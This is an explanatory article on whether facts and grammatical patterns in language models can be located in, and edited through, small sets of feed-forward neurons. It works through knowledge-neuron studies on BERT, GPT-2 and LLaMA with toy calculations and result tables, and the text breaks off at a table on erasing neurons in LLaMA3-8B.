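# Locating and editing facts and tasks in small sets of transformer neurons

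## What it means to locate or edit a fact in a neuron

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. After "The capital of Ireland is", a good one puts most of its probability on "Dublin". Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The model has only its weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no table that lists countries with their capitals. Researchers who study localisation investigate whether a fact like this one, or a skill such as adding two numbers, depends on a small part of the model, perhaps a handful of neurons. In model editing, researchers change some weights so that one answer changes and the others stay the same. Editing methods have often started from a localisation result, on the reasoning that a fact stored in a few neurons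 should be easy to change there.

### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so in "The capital of Ireland is", the vector at "is" can pick up information about Ireland. The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP layer, then processes each token position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector, and the growing sum is called the running representation, or residual stream. At the end, the model takes the dot product of this sum with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher result makes that token more probable. Most work on neurons relies on splitting a prediction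 into contributions from single parts of the model. This is possible because each part only adds to the sum, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

Leaving out small constant terms, the feed-forward layer computes

FFN(h) = f(hK)V

where h is the running representation, K and V are matrices of weights, and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The same formula, neuron by neuron, is

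FFN(h) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = f(h·kᵢ).

Neuron i has a key kᵢ (a column of K), which determines which inputs activate it, and a value vector vᵢ (a row of V). The neuron multiplies vᵢ by its activation mᵢ, a single number, and adds the result to the running representation.

In a toy model, the running representation has just two numbers, and after "The capital of Ireland is" it is h = (1, 2). The stored vector for "Dublin" is (2, 0) and the one for "London" is (0, 1.5), so Dublin scores 2 and London scores 3. If these were the only two words, Dublin would have a probability of 27%. A new neuron with the key (1, 1) and the value vector (0.5, 0) would have an activation of 1 + 2 = 3, so it would add (1.5, 0) to the running representation. This would raise Dublin's score from 2 to 5 and its probability to 88%, while London's score would stay at 3.

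For a word w with stored vector e, the neuron shifts the score by mᵢ(e·vᵢ), here 3 × 1. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) derive this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They point out that e·vᵢ comes from the weights alone and is the same for every text, while mᵢ depends on the text. In a real model, later layers also act on the neuron's output, so this direct shift is only part of its effect.

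Llama, Gemma and OLMo use a gated version of the layer, in which each neuron has two input vectors, a gate and a linear input. The neuron's activation is the product of the results from these two vectors, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes. The layer's output is still a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation (*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, 2025). But a gated activation can be strongly negative, so the same neuron may raise Dublin's score on one prompt and lower it on another.

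### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The idea that such neurons might hold knowledge goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already noticed that the formula above nearly matches that of a key-value memory, which compares a query with a set of keys and returns a blend of the matching values. To find out what the memories contain, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They drew ten neurons at random from every layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for each of the 160 neurons. For example, a neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer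 to text about television shows.

The evidence for value vectors is weaker. The researchers used each value vector to rank the words of the vocabulary, then checked whether the top word was the actual next word in the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 on the match rate rose to 3.5%. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but the simplest account, in which a neuron detects one pattern and predicts one word, still fails for more than 96% of neurons. The 2022 paper had more success looking for concepts instead of exact next words. In the same Wikipedia model, annotators could assign 55.1% of the value vectors' top words to some recognisable concept, against 22.7% for random vectors.

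Other numbers from the 2020 experiment are hard to reconcile with the idea of one neuron per fact. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. If the layer is a memory, its output is a sum over hundreds of entries. The later search for "knowledge neurons" aimed to find the few entries that matter most to one fact.

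### Sparse, low-rank and diffuse changes

Editing and fine-tuning (further training on new data) both change a model's weights, and the change can be small in different senses. A sparse change alters few weights or few neurons. A low-rank change may alter every weight in a matrix, but each row of the change is a mixture of the same few rows. A diffuse change consists of many small differences and is neither sparse nor low-rank.

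In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry changes only 1,000 of the million weights, but the change has rank 1,000, the maximum, whereas adding 0.1 to every entry is a rank-one change. Giving three neurons new value vectors replaces three rows of V, so the change is sparse and has rank at most three. A rank-one change to V, however, can alter the value vector of every neuron in the layer. Some training methods restrict the change from the start. *Super-Tuning* (2026) compares low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the rank of the change, with sparse adaptation, which restricts the number of weights that change.

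Ordinary training can leave most of a model's weights unchanged and still make a change of nearly full rank. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, but in the four models for which the paper lists ranks, the changes had over 99% of the maximum rank. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

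These measurements are easy to get wrong. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, reports a first round of fine-tuning runs in which 77% to 98% of the weights never moved, because a 16-bit number format had rounded small changes away. With 32-bit weights, practically all of them moved. The models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared also use a 16-bit format, so rounding may explain part of their sparsity. The same update can also fairly be called diffuse or concentrated, depending on the measure. By a plain count of directions, one of Altaf's updates had 97% of full rank, close to the 99.6% for random noise. But its strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's energy (its summed squared size), against 0.6% for noise.

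### Testing a set of neurons

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with something uninformative to see what the model can no longer do. In the toy model, changing the activation from 3 to 0 makes London the top answer again. Zero is a crude choice because it can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the neuron's average over a dataset instead. A third option is to copy in the activation from another prompt, such as "The capital of France is".

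Doubling the toy neuron's activation to 6 instead raises Dublin's score to 8. In GPT-2, a real model, Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons because their value vectors favour words such as "safe" and "thank", then fixed their activations at a high value. Toxic completions on a set of difficult prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while the model became slightly worse at predicting text in general. The ten neurons gave a lot of control over toxicity, but this does not locate toxicity in them, because the researchers chose neurons that promote non-toxic words.

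Stronger claims need more tests. Suppose an attribution method scores neurons by their estimated contribution to an answer and selects ten in layers 8 to 10 for the prompt "The capital of Ireland is". The intact model gives "Dublin" a 90% probability. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Test | Question | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Does removing the ten destroy the answer? | Dublin falls to 8%; removing ten random neurons from the same layers leaves it at 89% | Pass |
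| Sufficiency | Does the answer survive if only the ten remain active in layers 8 to 10? | Dublin falls to 15% | Fail |
| Specificity | Does removing the ten harm this answer much more than others? | Paris, for France, falls from 92% to 12%; arithmetic stays intact | Fail for Dublin, pass for capitals |
| Consistency | Does the method find the same neurons for a reworded question? | Two of the ten recur | Fail |

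The ten neurons are more likely to help with capital cities in general, when the prompt contains the words "capital of", than to store the capital of Ireland, which is what someone who ran only the necessity test would conclude.

A group of neurons can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, as when either of two groups can produce Dublin alone. A group can also be necessary without being sufficient, as when producing Dublin takes both groups together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes how to test for each property. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the normal run tests necessity, and copying them from the normal run into the altered prompt tests sufficiency.

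Whether a group of neurons is sufficient also depends on which other parts of the model stay active. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) switch off the other neurons only in chosen layers that contain part of the group, and leave attention and all remaining layers active. They therefore also check that switching off those chosen layers almost entirely damages the prediction. Without this check, a group could seem sufficient only because its layers don't matter for that prompt.

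Researchers usually test whether a group of neurons is necessary by comparing it with random neurons, as in the table, but this is a weak check. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a group that had a larger effect than random neurons yet showed no sign of carrying anything specific to the questions under test. Swapping in activations from other questions revealed this. In many of the paper's cases, two separate parts of a group could each produce the effect, and many different small sets could easily flip an answer that had only a narrow lead.

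In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) systematically tested specificity and consistency across six tasks and five models. For each example, they selected the top-scoring 10% of neurons. The sets were specific, since removing a task's own recurring neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's. But they were barely consistent, since neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the typical example's set. When the units were whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, the recurring share rose to between 78% and 89%, depending on the attribution method, but removing one task's set hurt another task nearly as much as its own. Whether a task appears to use the same parts across examples therefore depends on the size of the parts.

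### Testing an edit

Now suppose someone edits the model so that Ireland's capital becomes Cork. A false fact is useful here, because the model is unlikely to have given that answer already. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, set out the three standard tests. Reliability: after "The capital of Ireland is", the top answer is now Cork. Generalisation: it is also Cork after a rewording such as "Which city is Ireland's capital?" Locality: unrelated answers, such as the capital of France, stay as they were. (Some papers call locality "specificity", which invites confusion with the ablation test.)

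The definitions vary in ways that affect scores. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) counts an edit as effective once the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit from Dublin to Cork would therefore count if the model gave Cork a probability of 30% and Dublin 25%, even if a third word were more probable than both. *HoReN* (2026) explains that locality compares the edited model's answers with the original model's rather than with the correct answers. If the original model gave Lyon as the capital of France, the edited model passes by still giving Lyon.

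An editing method can do well on two of these tests and fail the third. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned selected layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on false facts, reliability was 99.9% and generalisation 97.5%, but locality was 1.0%, meaning that nearly all the unrelated answers had changed too. The three tests also don't cover what follows from a fact. For example, if Cork is the capital of Ireland, then Ireland's capital is in the province of Munster. On questions one step away like this, the best of the seven methods they tried on GPT-J scored 55%.

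### Three claims about where a fact is

"The model stores this fact in these neurons" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. It can mean that someone can read the information from the activations of a few units, that intervening on a few units changes the answer, or that changing a few weights alters the knowledge, in the sense that the edit passes tests like those above.

Reading is the easiest to achieve. A researcher can train a small classifier on a few activations to tell Ireland prompts from France prompts. But a neuron may track Ireland perfectly and still have a value vector with no effect downstream, in which case ablating the neuron would not change the model's output.

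A neuron can also influence an answer without carrying readable information about the prompt. If a neuron had the same activation on every prompt, removing it might ruin the answer about Dublin, but you couldn't tell from its activation which country the prompt mentions. Shilov and colleagues found something close to this in Llama-3.1-8B, where 17 neurons ranked among the most influential in their layers on more than a fifth of all prompts.

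A successful intervention does not guarantee a successful edit either. Ablation affects one run of the model, while an edit to the weights affects every later prompt. If the toy neuron's value vector is rewritten to favour Cork, the model outputs Cork whenever that neuron is active, perhaps even when the prompt is about Denmark. It may still output Dublin when a reworded prompt activates other neurons. Ablation also only removes an answer, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons could carry a new one.

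Changing a model's answer by editing a neuron doesn't show that the original answer came from that neuron, because many neurons add to each answer's score. In the toy model, Dublin ends with a score of 5. A change anywhere else that gives Cork a score of 8 on this prompt makes Cork the answer, even though the Dublin neuron is unchanged. A method called T-Patcher does something like this on purpose. It freezes the original weights and adds one new neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake it corrects. The new neuron did not exist before the edit, so it cannot be where the old answer came from. On GPT-J, Yao and colleagues measured 97% reliability, 95% generalisation and 96% locality for T-Patcher on one question-answering benchmark, though locality fell to 8% on a benchmark of false facts.

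## Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "knowledge neuron" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, a transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. The version they used has 12 blocks with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Starting from the key-value picture of Geva and colleagues, they looked for the few neurons that express each fact. They searched only feed-forward neurons at the position of the blank. For "The capital of Ireland is ___", this excluded any contribution from attention or from neurons at the position of "Ireland".

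### Scoring one neuron

The gradient, the rate at which the answer's probability changes as a neuron's activation changes, can miss the neuron's contribution because it only describes tiny changes around the current activation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0. The paper instead uses integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along the path from a neutral baseline to the actual input.

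Sundararajan and colleagues designed this for a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Dai and colleagues apply it to one neuron at a time, with zero as the baseline:

Score(i) = mᵢ ∫₀¹ P′(αmᵢ) dα

Here mᵢ is the neuron's actual activation on the prompt, P(x) is the probability of the correct answer when the researchers set that activation to x, and P′ is the gradient of P. They approximate the integral in 20 steps:

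Score(i) ≈ (mᵢ/20) × [P′(mᵢ/20) + P′(2mᵢ/20) + … + P′(mᵢ)]

The toy neuron from the previous section had an activation of 3, and each unit of activation added 1 to Dublin's score. With London as the only rival, Dublin's probability is 27% at an activation of 0, then 50%, 73% and 88% at 1, 2 and 3. The gradient of this probability is P(1 − P), which is 0.250, 0.197 and 0.105 at the last three points. With three steps instead of 20, the neuron's attribution score is therefore (3/3) × (0.250 + 0.197 + 0.105) = 0.55. Twenty steps give 0.605, and the exact integral is 0.612. Multiplying the activation by the final gradient alone would give 0.31, about half the exact value, because the probability is already levelling off at 88%.

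The exact score, 0.612, is also the difference between 88% and 27%. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients sum to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline. Dai and colleagues' formula varies only one neuron at a time, so that neuron's score is the whole difference, which is the drop in probability from zeroing it alone (apart from the approximation error). If either of two neurons could produce "Dublin" without the other, both would score low. Other researchers have since applied integrated gradients to internal neurons in different ways, and Arora and colleagues point out that these variants don't necessarily keep the original's guarantees.

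### Filtering across wordings

A neuron can score highly on a prompt for reasons largely unrelated to the fact, such as promoting nouns after "is". Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact would share the neurons that express it, but not those that respond to grammar or particular words. To use this assumption, they needed many wordings of each fact.

Dai and colleagues took their prompts from ParaRel, a dataset of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built it for *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) to check whether models answer paraphrases consistently. They started with one existing pattern per relation and added correct paraphrases from an automatically generated collection, others they found in Wikipedia, and some they wrote themselves. Dai and colleagues kept the 34 relations with at least four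 patterns, which gave them 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts, or about nine prompts per fact.

Dai and colleagues filtered the neurons in two stages. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of that prompt's highest score. They then kept the neurons that passed on more than a set percentage of the fact's prompts. This threshold started at 70%, so with nine prompts a neuron had to pass on at least seven. For each relation, they moved it in steps of five percentage points until the average fact had between two and five neurons.

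The small count is therefore partly a product of the method. When Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) held the threshold at 70% in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, the average number of neurons per fact ranged from 0.17 to 29, depending on the relation. Even 29 is a tiny fraction of 36,864, so the tuning can't be the whole explanation. The 20% cutoff also lowers the count. It would discard a hundred neurons that each had a tenth of the top neuron's score, even though together they might contribute far more than the top neuron. The number of neurons that remain is therefore a poor measure of how much of the answer they account for.

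The filter also assumes that BERT treats paraphrases as the same question, which is only partly true. Elazar and colleagues found that this size of BERT gave the same answer to two paraphrases only 58.5% of the time, even when choosing from a restricted list of candidates. A neuron that matters for only one wording may therefore be part of how BERT answers that wording, rather than a false positive.

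BERT's accuracy in the same experiments was 45.8%. The attribution formula uses the correct answer whether or not BERT would give it, so some "knowledge neurons" may correspond to facts that BERT gets wrong.

### What the neurons have in common

Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. The fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin) had two. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. For comparison, they ran the same filter on each neuron's activation instead of its attribution score. This selected 3.96 neurons per fact, but facts with the same relation shared 2.85 of them and facts with different relations shared 1.92. The neurons selected by attribution were therefore more specific than those selected by activation, many of which were active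 across different relations.

Two facts with the same relation share an average of 1.23 neurons, nearly a third of a typical fact's total. This overlap is harder to reconcile with the idea that each neuron stores a single fact, because a neuron that helps with both Dublin and Paris can't distinguish between them. It may instead respond to the relation, or to the kind of word that should fill the blank.

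In their next experiment, Dai and colleagues used Bing to collect web sentences for each fact and measured how active the fact's knowledge neurons were. The average activation was 0.485 in sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out. It was 0.019 in sentences selected only for containing the subject, with random words blanked out, and −0.018 in random sentences. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on sentences describing Dublin as "the capital and largest city" and much less active on one describing it as an "iconic destination". So the neurons respond to new text about capitals. But the blank hides a city in the first group and an arbitrary word in the second, so the difference in activation can't be attributed to the fact alone. A better control would have been sentences about the capitals of other countries.

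### Suppressing and doubling the neurons

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average. Doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so an answer that starts at 60% would fall to about 43% or rise to about 79%. Zeroing the neurons chosen by activation lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%. (The first preprint had larger effects for knowledge neurons, a decrease of 37.03% and an increase of 46.42%, according to Synced (2021), a technology news site.)

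This is a large effect for about four neurons out of 36,864. However, the suppression result is less independent than it looks, because Dai and colleagues selected neurons by attribution score, which already estimates the drop from zeroing a neuron. Doubling the activations is a fairer test, since the scores only cover activations between zero and the actual value.

With the knowledge neurons suppressed, the correct answer kept about 71% of its original probability on average. The neurons therefore contribute to the answer but are not strictly necessary for it. Dai and colleagues did not test whether they are sufficient.

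The effects may also be less specific than the small overlap between relations suggests. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) applied Dai and colleagues' method to a multilingual version of BERT. They suppressed and amplified each fact's neurons and compared the change in that fact's probability with the change in an unrelated fact's. For English, the ratios for suppression and amplification added up to 3.944, so on average a fact's neurons changed its probability only about twice as much as they changed an unrelated fact's. Chen and colleagues also replaced the zero baseline with activations from prompts in which they had masked a word. This raised the sum only slightly in English, to 4.035, but in Chinese it rose from 5.579 to 10.285, so the choice of baseline can greatly affect how specific the neurons are.

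### Rewriting a fact

To change a fact, Dai and colleagues edited the value vectors of its knowledge neurons. They first dropped every neuron that belonged to 10% or more of the facts with the same relation, to limit the damage to other capitals, for instance. For each neuron they kept, about four per fact, they subtracted the embedding of the old answer (BERT's stored vector for that word) and added eight times the embedding of the new one:

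new vᵢ = vᵢ − e(old) + 8e(new)

In the toy model, Dublin's stored vector is (2, 0), London's is (0, 1.5), and the neuron's value vector is (0.5, 0). Changing the answer from Dublin to London gives

(0.5, 0) − (2, 0) + 8 × (0, 1.5) = (−1.5, 12)

The neuron's activation is still 3, so it now adds (−4.5, 36) to the running representation. Dublin's score falls from 5 to −7 and London's rises from 3 to 57.

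In BERT, thousands of other neurons also affect the answer, and later blocks process most of what the new vectors add. Dai and colleagues tried the edit on ten facts per relation that BERT already answered correctly, each time with a random new answer of the same type, such as another city. BERT's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. The same edit to an equal number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

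The gap between 34.4% and 0% shows that not just any four neurons would work, but random neurons are a weak control. Editing a neuron's value vector has no effect on a prompt where the neuron is inactive, and many neurons in Geva and colleagues' model were inactive on a typical input. Random neurons also come from all 12 layers, while knowledge neurons are mostly near the output. Neurons with high activations in the top layers would have been a stronger control. Adding eight copies of "London" to their value vectors might work too, in which case the edit's success would be little evidence of where "Dublin" came from.

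The edit fails about two times in three. It did even worse on GPT-J, a larger model. Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which its reliability was 11.34% on one question-answering benchmark and 1.66% on a benchmark of false facts. Later methods for editing neurons use more elaborate procedures to choose the neurons and compute the change.

### Erasing a relation

Dai and colleagues also tried to remove whole relations. They chose four that often involve personal information. For each relation, they collected the knowledge neurons of every fact with that relation and kept the 20 that occurred most often. They then set the value vectors of those 20 neurons to zero, which has the same effect as suppressing the neurons on every prompt.

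They measured the result in perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct word. A model choosing evenly among 28 words would have a perplexity of 28.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Rise on that relation | Rise on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 106.6% | 1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 36.7% | 4.2% |
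| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 128.2% | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 | 141.2% | 10.1% |

The 20 neurons are about 0.05% of the total. This result is the study's best evidence for specificity, because in every case the chosen relation was impaired far more than the others were on average. It also fits the overlap figures, since neurons shared by many facts with the same relation are a better target for removing that relation than for changing a single fact.

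"Erasing" is too strong a word. A rise in perplexity from 28.0 to 38.3 means the typical probability of the correct country fell from about 3.6% to 2.6%. For places of birth, the typical probability was below 0.1% before Dai and colleagues changed anything, so there was little knowledge to erase. The average over other relations could also hide more serious damage to a closely related one. For example, ParaRel includes place of death, and neurons that help BERT name a birthplace might also help it name a place of death.

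### Influence without exclusive storage

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that neurons with high attribution scores in the last layer of GPT-2 Small influence answers without storing facts. Unlike BERT, GPT-2 Small sees only the text to the left of the word it is predicting. Balogh identified the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". On average, 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 belonged to a group of 27 neurons that, according to Balogh, do general work such as promoting common function words or suppressing wrong candidates.

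When Balogh zeroed the top 20 neurons, the probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points. This is puzzling, because under Dai and colleagues' formula a positive score means that zeroing the neuron lowers the probability. Perhaps the neurons interact strongly when they are zeroed together, or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. Balogh looked at only one layer, took a fixed number of neurons per prompt, and did not filter them across wordings, so the experiment does not fully repeat the one on BERT. It does show that a high attribution score does not prove that a neuron stores a fact, but Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT do.

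Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence against the idea that a fact has one unique set of neurons. They identified pairs of knowledge neurons in which suppressing either one barely changed the answer's probability, but suppressing both lowered it substantially. These pairs appeared in ordinary BERT and GPT-2 as well as in multilingual models, so they are not just separate copies of a fact for separate languages. Chen and colleagues conclude that both neurons store the fact, but the experiment only shows that each can make up for the loss of the other. That means a search that zeroes one neuron at a time cannot reliably find all the neurons involved.

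Dai and colleagues call their editing experiments a proof of concept. They acknowledge that they tested only fill-in-the-blank prompts with single-word answers, didn't study how knowledge neurons interact, and left open whether a transformer can use the stored knowledge more generally, for instance in reasoning. They studied only facts because facts are easy to evaluate, but the attribution formula works for any word that fits the blank, so Niu and colleagues could later run the same search on grammar, with "this" or "these" as the answer.

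## The same search tried on grammar and reworded questions

In "Carl cures ___ horses", "those" fits the blank and "that" does not, because "horses" is plural. Niu and colleagues ran the knowledge-neuron search on sentences like this one, which depend on grammar rather than knowledge of the world, to test whether the neurons it finds are specific to facts.

### A singular and a plural neuron

The sentences come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. In one part of BLiMP, a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") comes directly before a noun. Niu and colleagues extracted 283 determiner-noun combinations, such as "those horses", and inserted each into 1,000 different sentences, which they used in place of a fact's paraphrases. They then applied Dai and colleagues' filter to BERT's neurons, again adjusting it until two to five neurons remained.

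Two neurons stood out. One, in the tenth of BERT's 12 blocks, came up for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". The other, in the eleventh block, came up for 93% of the combinations with "this", 75% of those with "that", and none of the plural ones. (The paper's appendix gives 88% and 81% instead.)

The full list of neurons is less clear-cut. The search identified a neuron in the last block for 92% of the "this" combinations and 90% of the "that" combinations, but Niu and colleagues excluded it because it also had high scores for 3% of the "these" combinations. It identified another for 85% of the "that" combinations and none of the "this" combinations, so that neuron seems to respond to a word rather than to grammatical number. When BERT had to predict the noun from the determiner ("that grocery store" or "stores"), the search returned more than twenty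 neurons for each number. Finding just two neurons therefore depends partly on using a task with only four possible answers.

Niu and colleagues then set each of the two neurons to zero. They measured the change in each word's probability as a percentage of the smaller of the before and after values, so halving counts as −100% and doubling as +100%. Without the plural neuron, every plural determiner became less likely, including "two", "several" and "various", which the search had not used. Most singular determiners became more likely, and words that go with both singular and plural nouns, such as "the" and "my", changed little. Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker, roughly opposite effect.

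These shifts rarely changed which word BERT preferred. It chose the correct determiner in 100% of the pairs before suppression and in 94.8% afterwards. In three variants, with irregular nouns or an added adjective, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. A large relative shift can leave the preferred word unchanged if that word starts far enough ahead. For example, if "those" starts at 80% and "that" at 1%, halving the first and doubling the second still leaves "those" ahead by 40% to 2%.

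Knowledge-neuron edits to facts rarely worked on GPT-J but did better on T5-XL. Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which the T5-XL edits had a reliability of 22.51% on one benchmark and 47.86% on the other, so the edits still failed more than half the time. These edits had to produce a particular new answer, which is harder than dislodging an old one, so the two sets of failure rates aren't directly comparable.

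### Patterns of expression

Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" significantly less likely. Grammar allows "scattered" before either kind of noun ("scattered rioting" is fine), but people write it more often before plurals. "Any", "all" and "unified" showed a similar but smaller effect. If the neuron implemented the agreement rule, suppressing it should not have changed the probabilities of these words. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together.

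They extend this conclusion to facts, arguing that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which people can often interpret but which don't amount to knowledge of grammar or the world. Part of their evidence is that edits made with ROME, an editor that changes a whole weight matrix, often failed to carry over to synonyms or reversed statements.

The search also finds a few neurons for grammar, where there is no fact to store, so finding a few neurons for a fact is weaker evidence that they store it. This counts against calling those neurons special and against the name "knowledge neuron". The grammar neurons alone are not evidence against fact neurons, because the attribution formula works for any word, and BERT could easily have some neurons that help with plurals and others that help with capital cities.

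The low flip rate is a better objection, but only to the idea that one neuron alone promotes plural determiners. Niu and colleagues suppressed only one neuron at a time. If BERT has several such neurons, suppressing one of them would produce the same low flip rate.

"Scattered" is their most direct evidence, but it is about grammar, where a rule can differ from the patterns of which words usually appear together. With facts, the two mostly agree. "Dublin" appears near "the capital of Ireland" because it is the capital, so a neuron could follow co-occurrence and carry the fact at the same time. A better test would use a fact for which the more familiar association is wrong. For example, "Sydney" probably appears near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, so the test could check which city the neurons for Australia's capital promote.

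Niu and colleagues also suggest that one mechanism may handle both grammar and facts, because the search localises them about equally well. They measure this by comparing the attribution scores of all the prompts for a fact or a grammatical pattern. The result is 1 if the scores are proportional across prompts and 0 if they have nothing in common. The similarity holds in BERT, where agreement between determiners and nouns scored between 0.55 and 0.67, within the range for facts (0.21 to 0.87). It doesn't hold in GPT-2, where agreement scored between 0.15 and 0.24, below the lowest score for any factual relation (0.27).

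Grammar and facts are linked more directly in GPT-2, where searches for each found some of the same neurons. Niu and colleagues list five neurons for "himself", as opposed to "herself". Three of them (1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer) are among the eight that Balogh found in the top 20 for nearly every factual prompt. A fourth neuron from Balogh's eight, 2173, is on Niu and colleagues' list for singular verbs. A neuron credited with "himself", "Paris" and "Jupiter" probably stores none of them. These four look like general-purpose neurons that score highly for many kinds of answer, which is a stronger reason to doubt the label than the existence of a separate plural neuron.

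### The same fact in other words

Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that recurred across most wordings of a fact, so their method could not show how much the neurons differ between wordings. Chen, Cao and colleagues, who had earlier found interchangeable pairs of neurons in BERT, measured that difference in *Knowledge Localization* (2024). They took 27,610 facts from ParaRel and searched for neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B separately for each wording.

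Their consistency score divides the number of neurons found for at least two wordings by the number found for any wording. A stricter version counts only neurons found for every wording. Suppose three wordings of a question about Ireland's capital give these neurons:

- wording 1: A, B, C
- wording 2: A, D, E
- wording 3: B, F, G

Two of the seven different neurons (A and B) occur more than once, so the score is 2/7, or 0.29. The strict score is 0 because no neuron occurs in all three.

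Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. To make sure the result didn't depend on one search method, they used three: Dai and colleagues' original, their own variant from the earlier paper, and a third that also builds on integrated gradients. All three methods classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent in LLaMA3-8B, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. With a threshold computed from the data instead of the fixed 0.1, the figure for LLaMA3-8B was 70%. Even the facts classed as consistent in that model under the fixed threshold had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

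But the score is flawed because it tends to fall as the number of wordings rises. Suppose each wording of a fact gives five neurons, two shared by every wording and three unique to that one. With two wordings, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. With nine, about the average in ParaRel, it is 2/29, or 0.07, and the fact counts as inconsistent. Yet Dai and colleagues' filter would keep only the two neurons that recur in all nine wordings. So the 77% figure shows that most of the neurons a search finds are tied to particular wordings, but it doesn't rule out a small shared core.

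An effect that carries over to reworded questions also doesn't prove that the neurons hold the fact. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, neurons that showed no sign of carrying anything specific to the questions still had an effect when the questions were reworded.

### Erasing one wording or all of them

If a shared core did most of the work, erasing the neurons found for one wording should also damage the answers to the others. Chen and colleagues tried this by setting the neurons' value vectors to zero. They erased either the neurons for one wording or the combined neurons for all of a fact's wordings. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B:

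| Facts | Neurons erased | Original question now wrong | Rewordings now wrong | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | All wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | One wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | All wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

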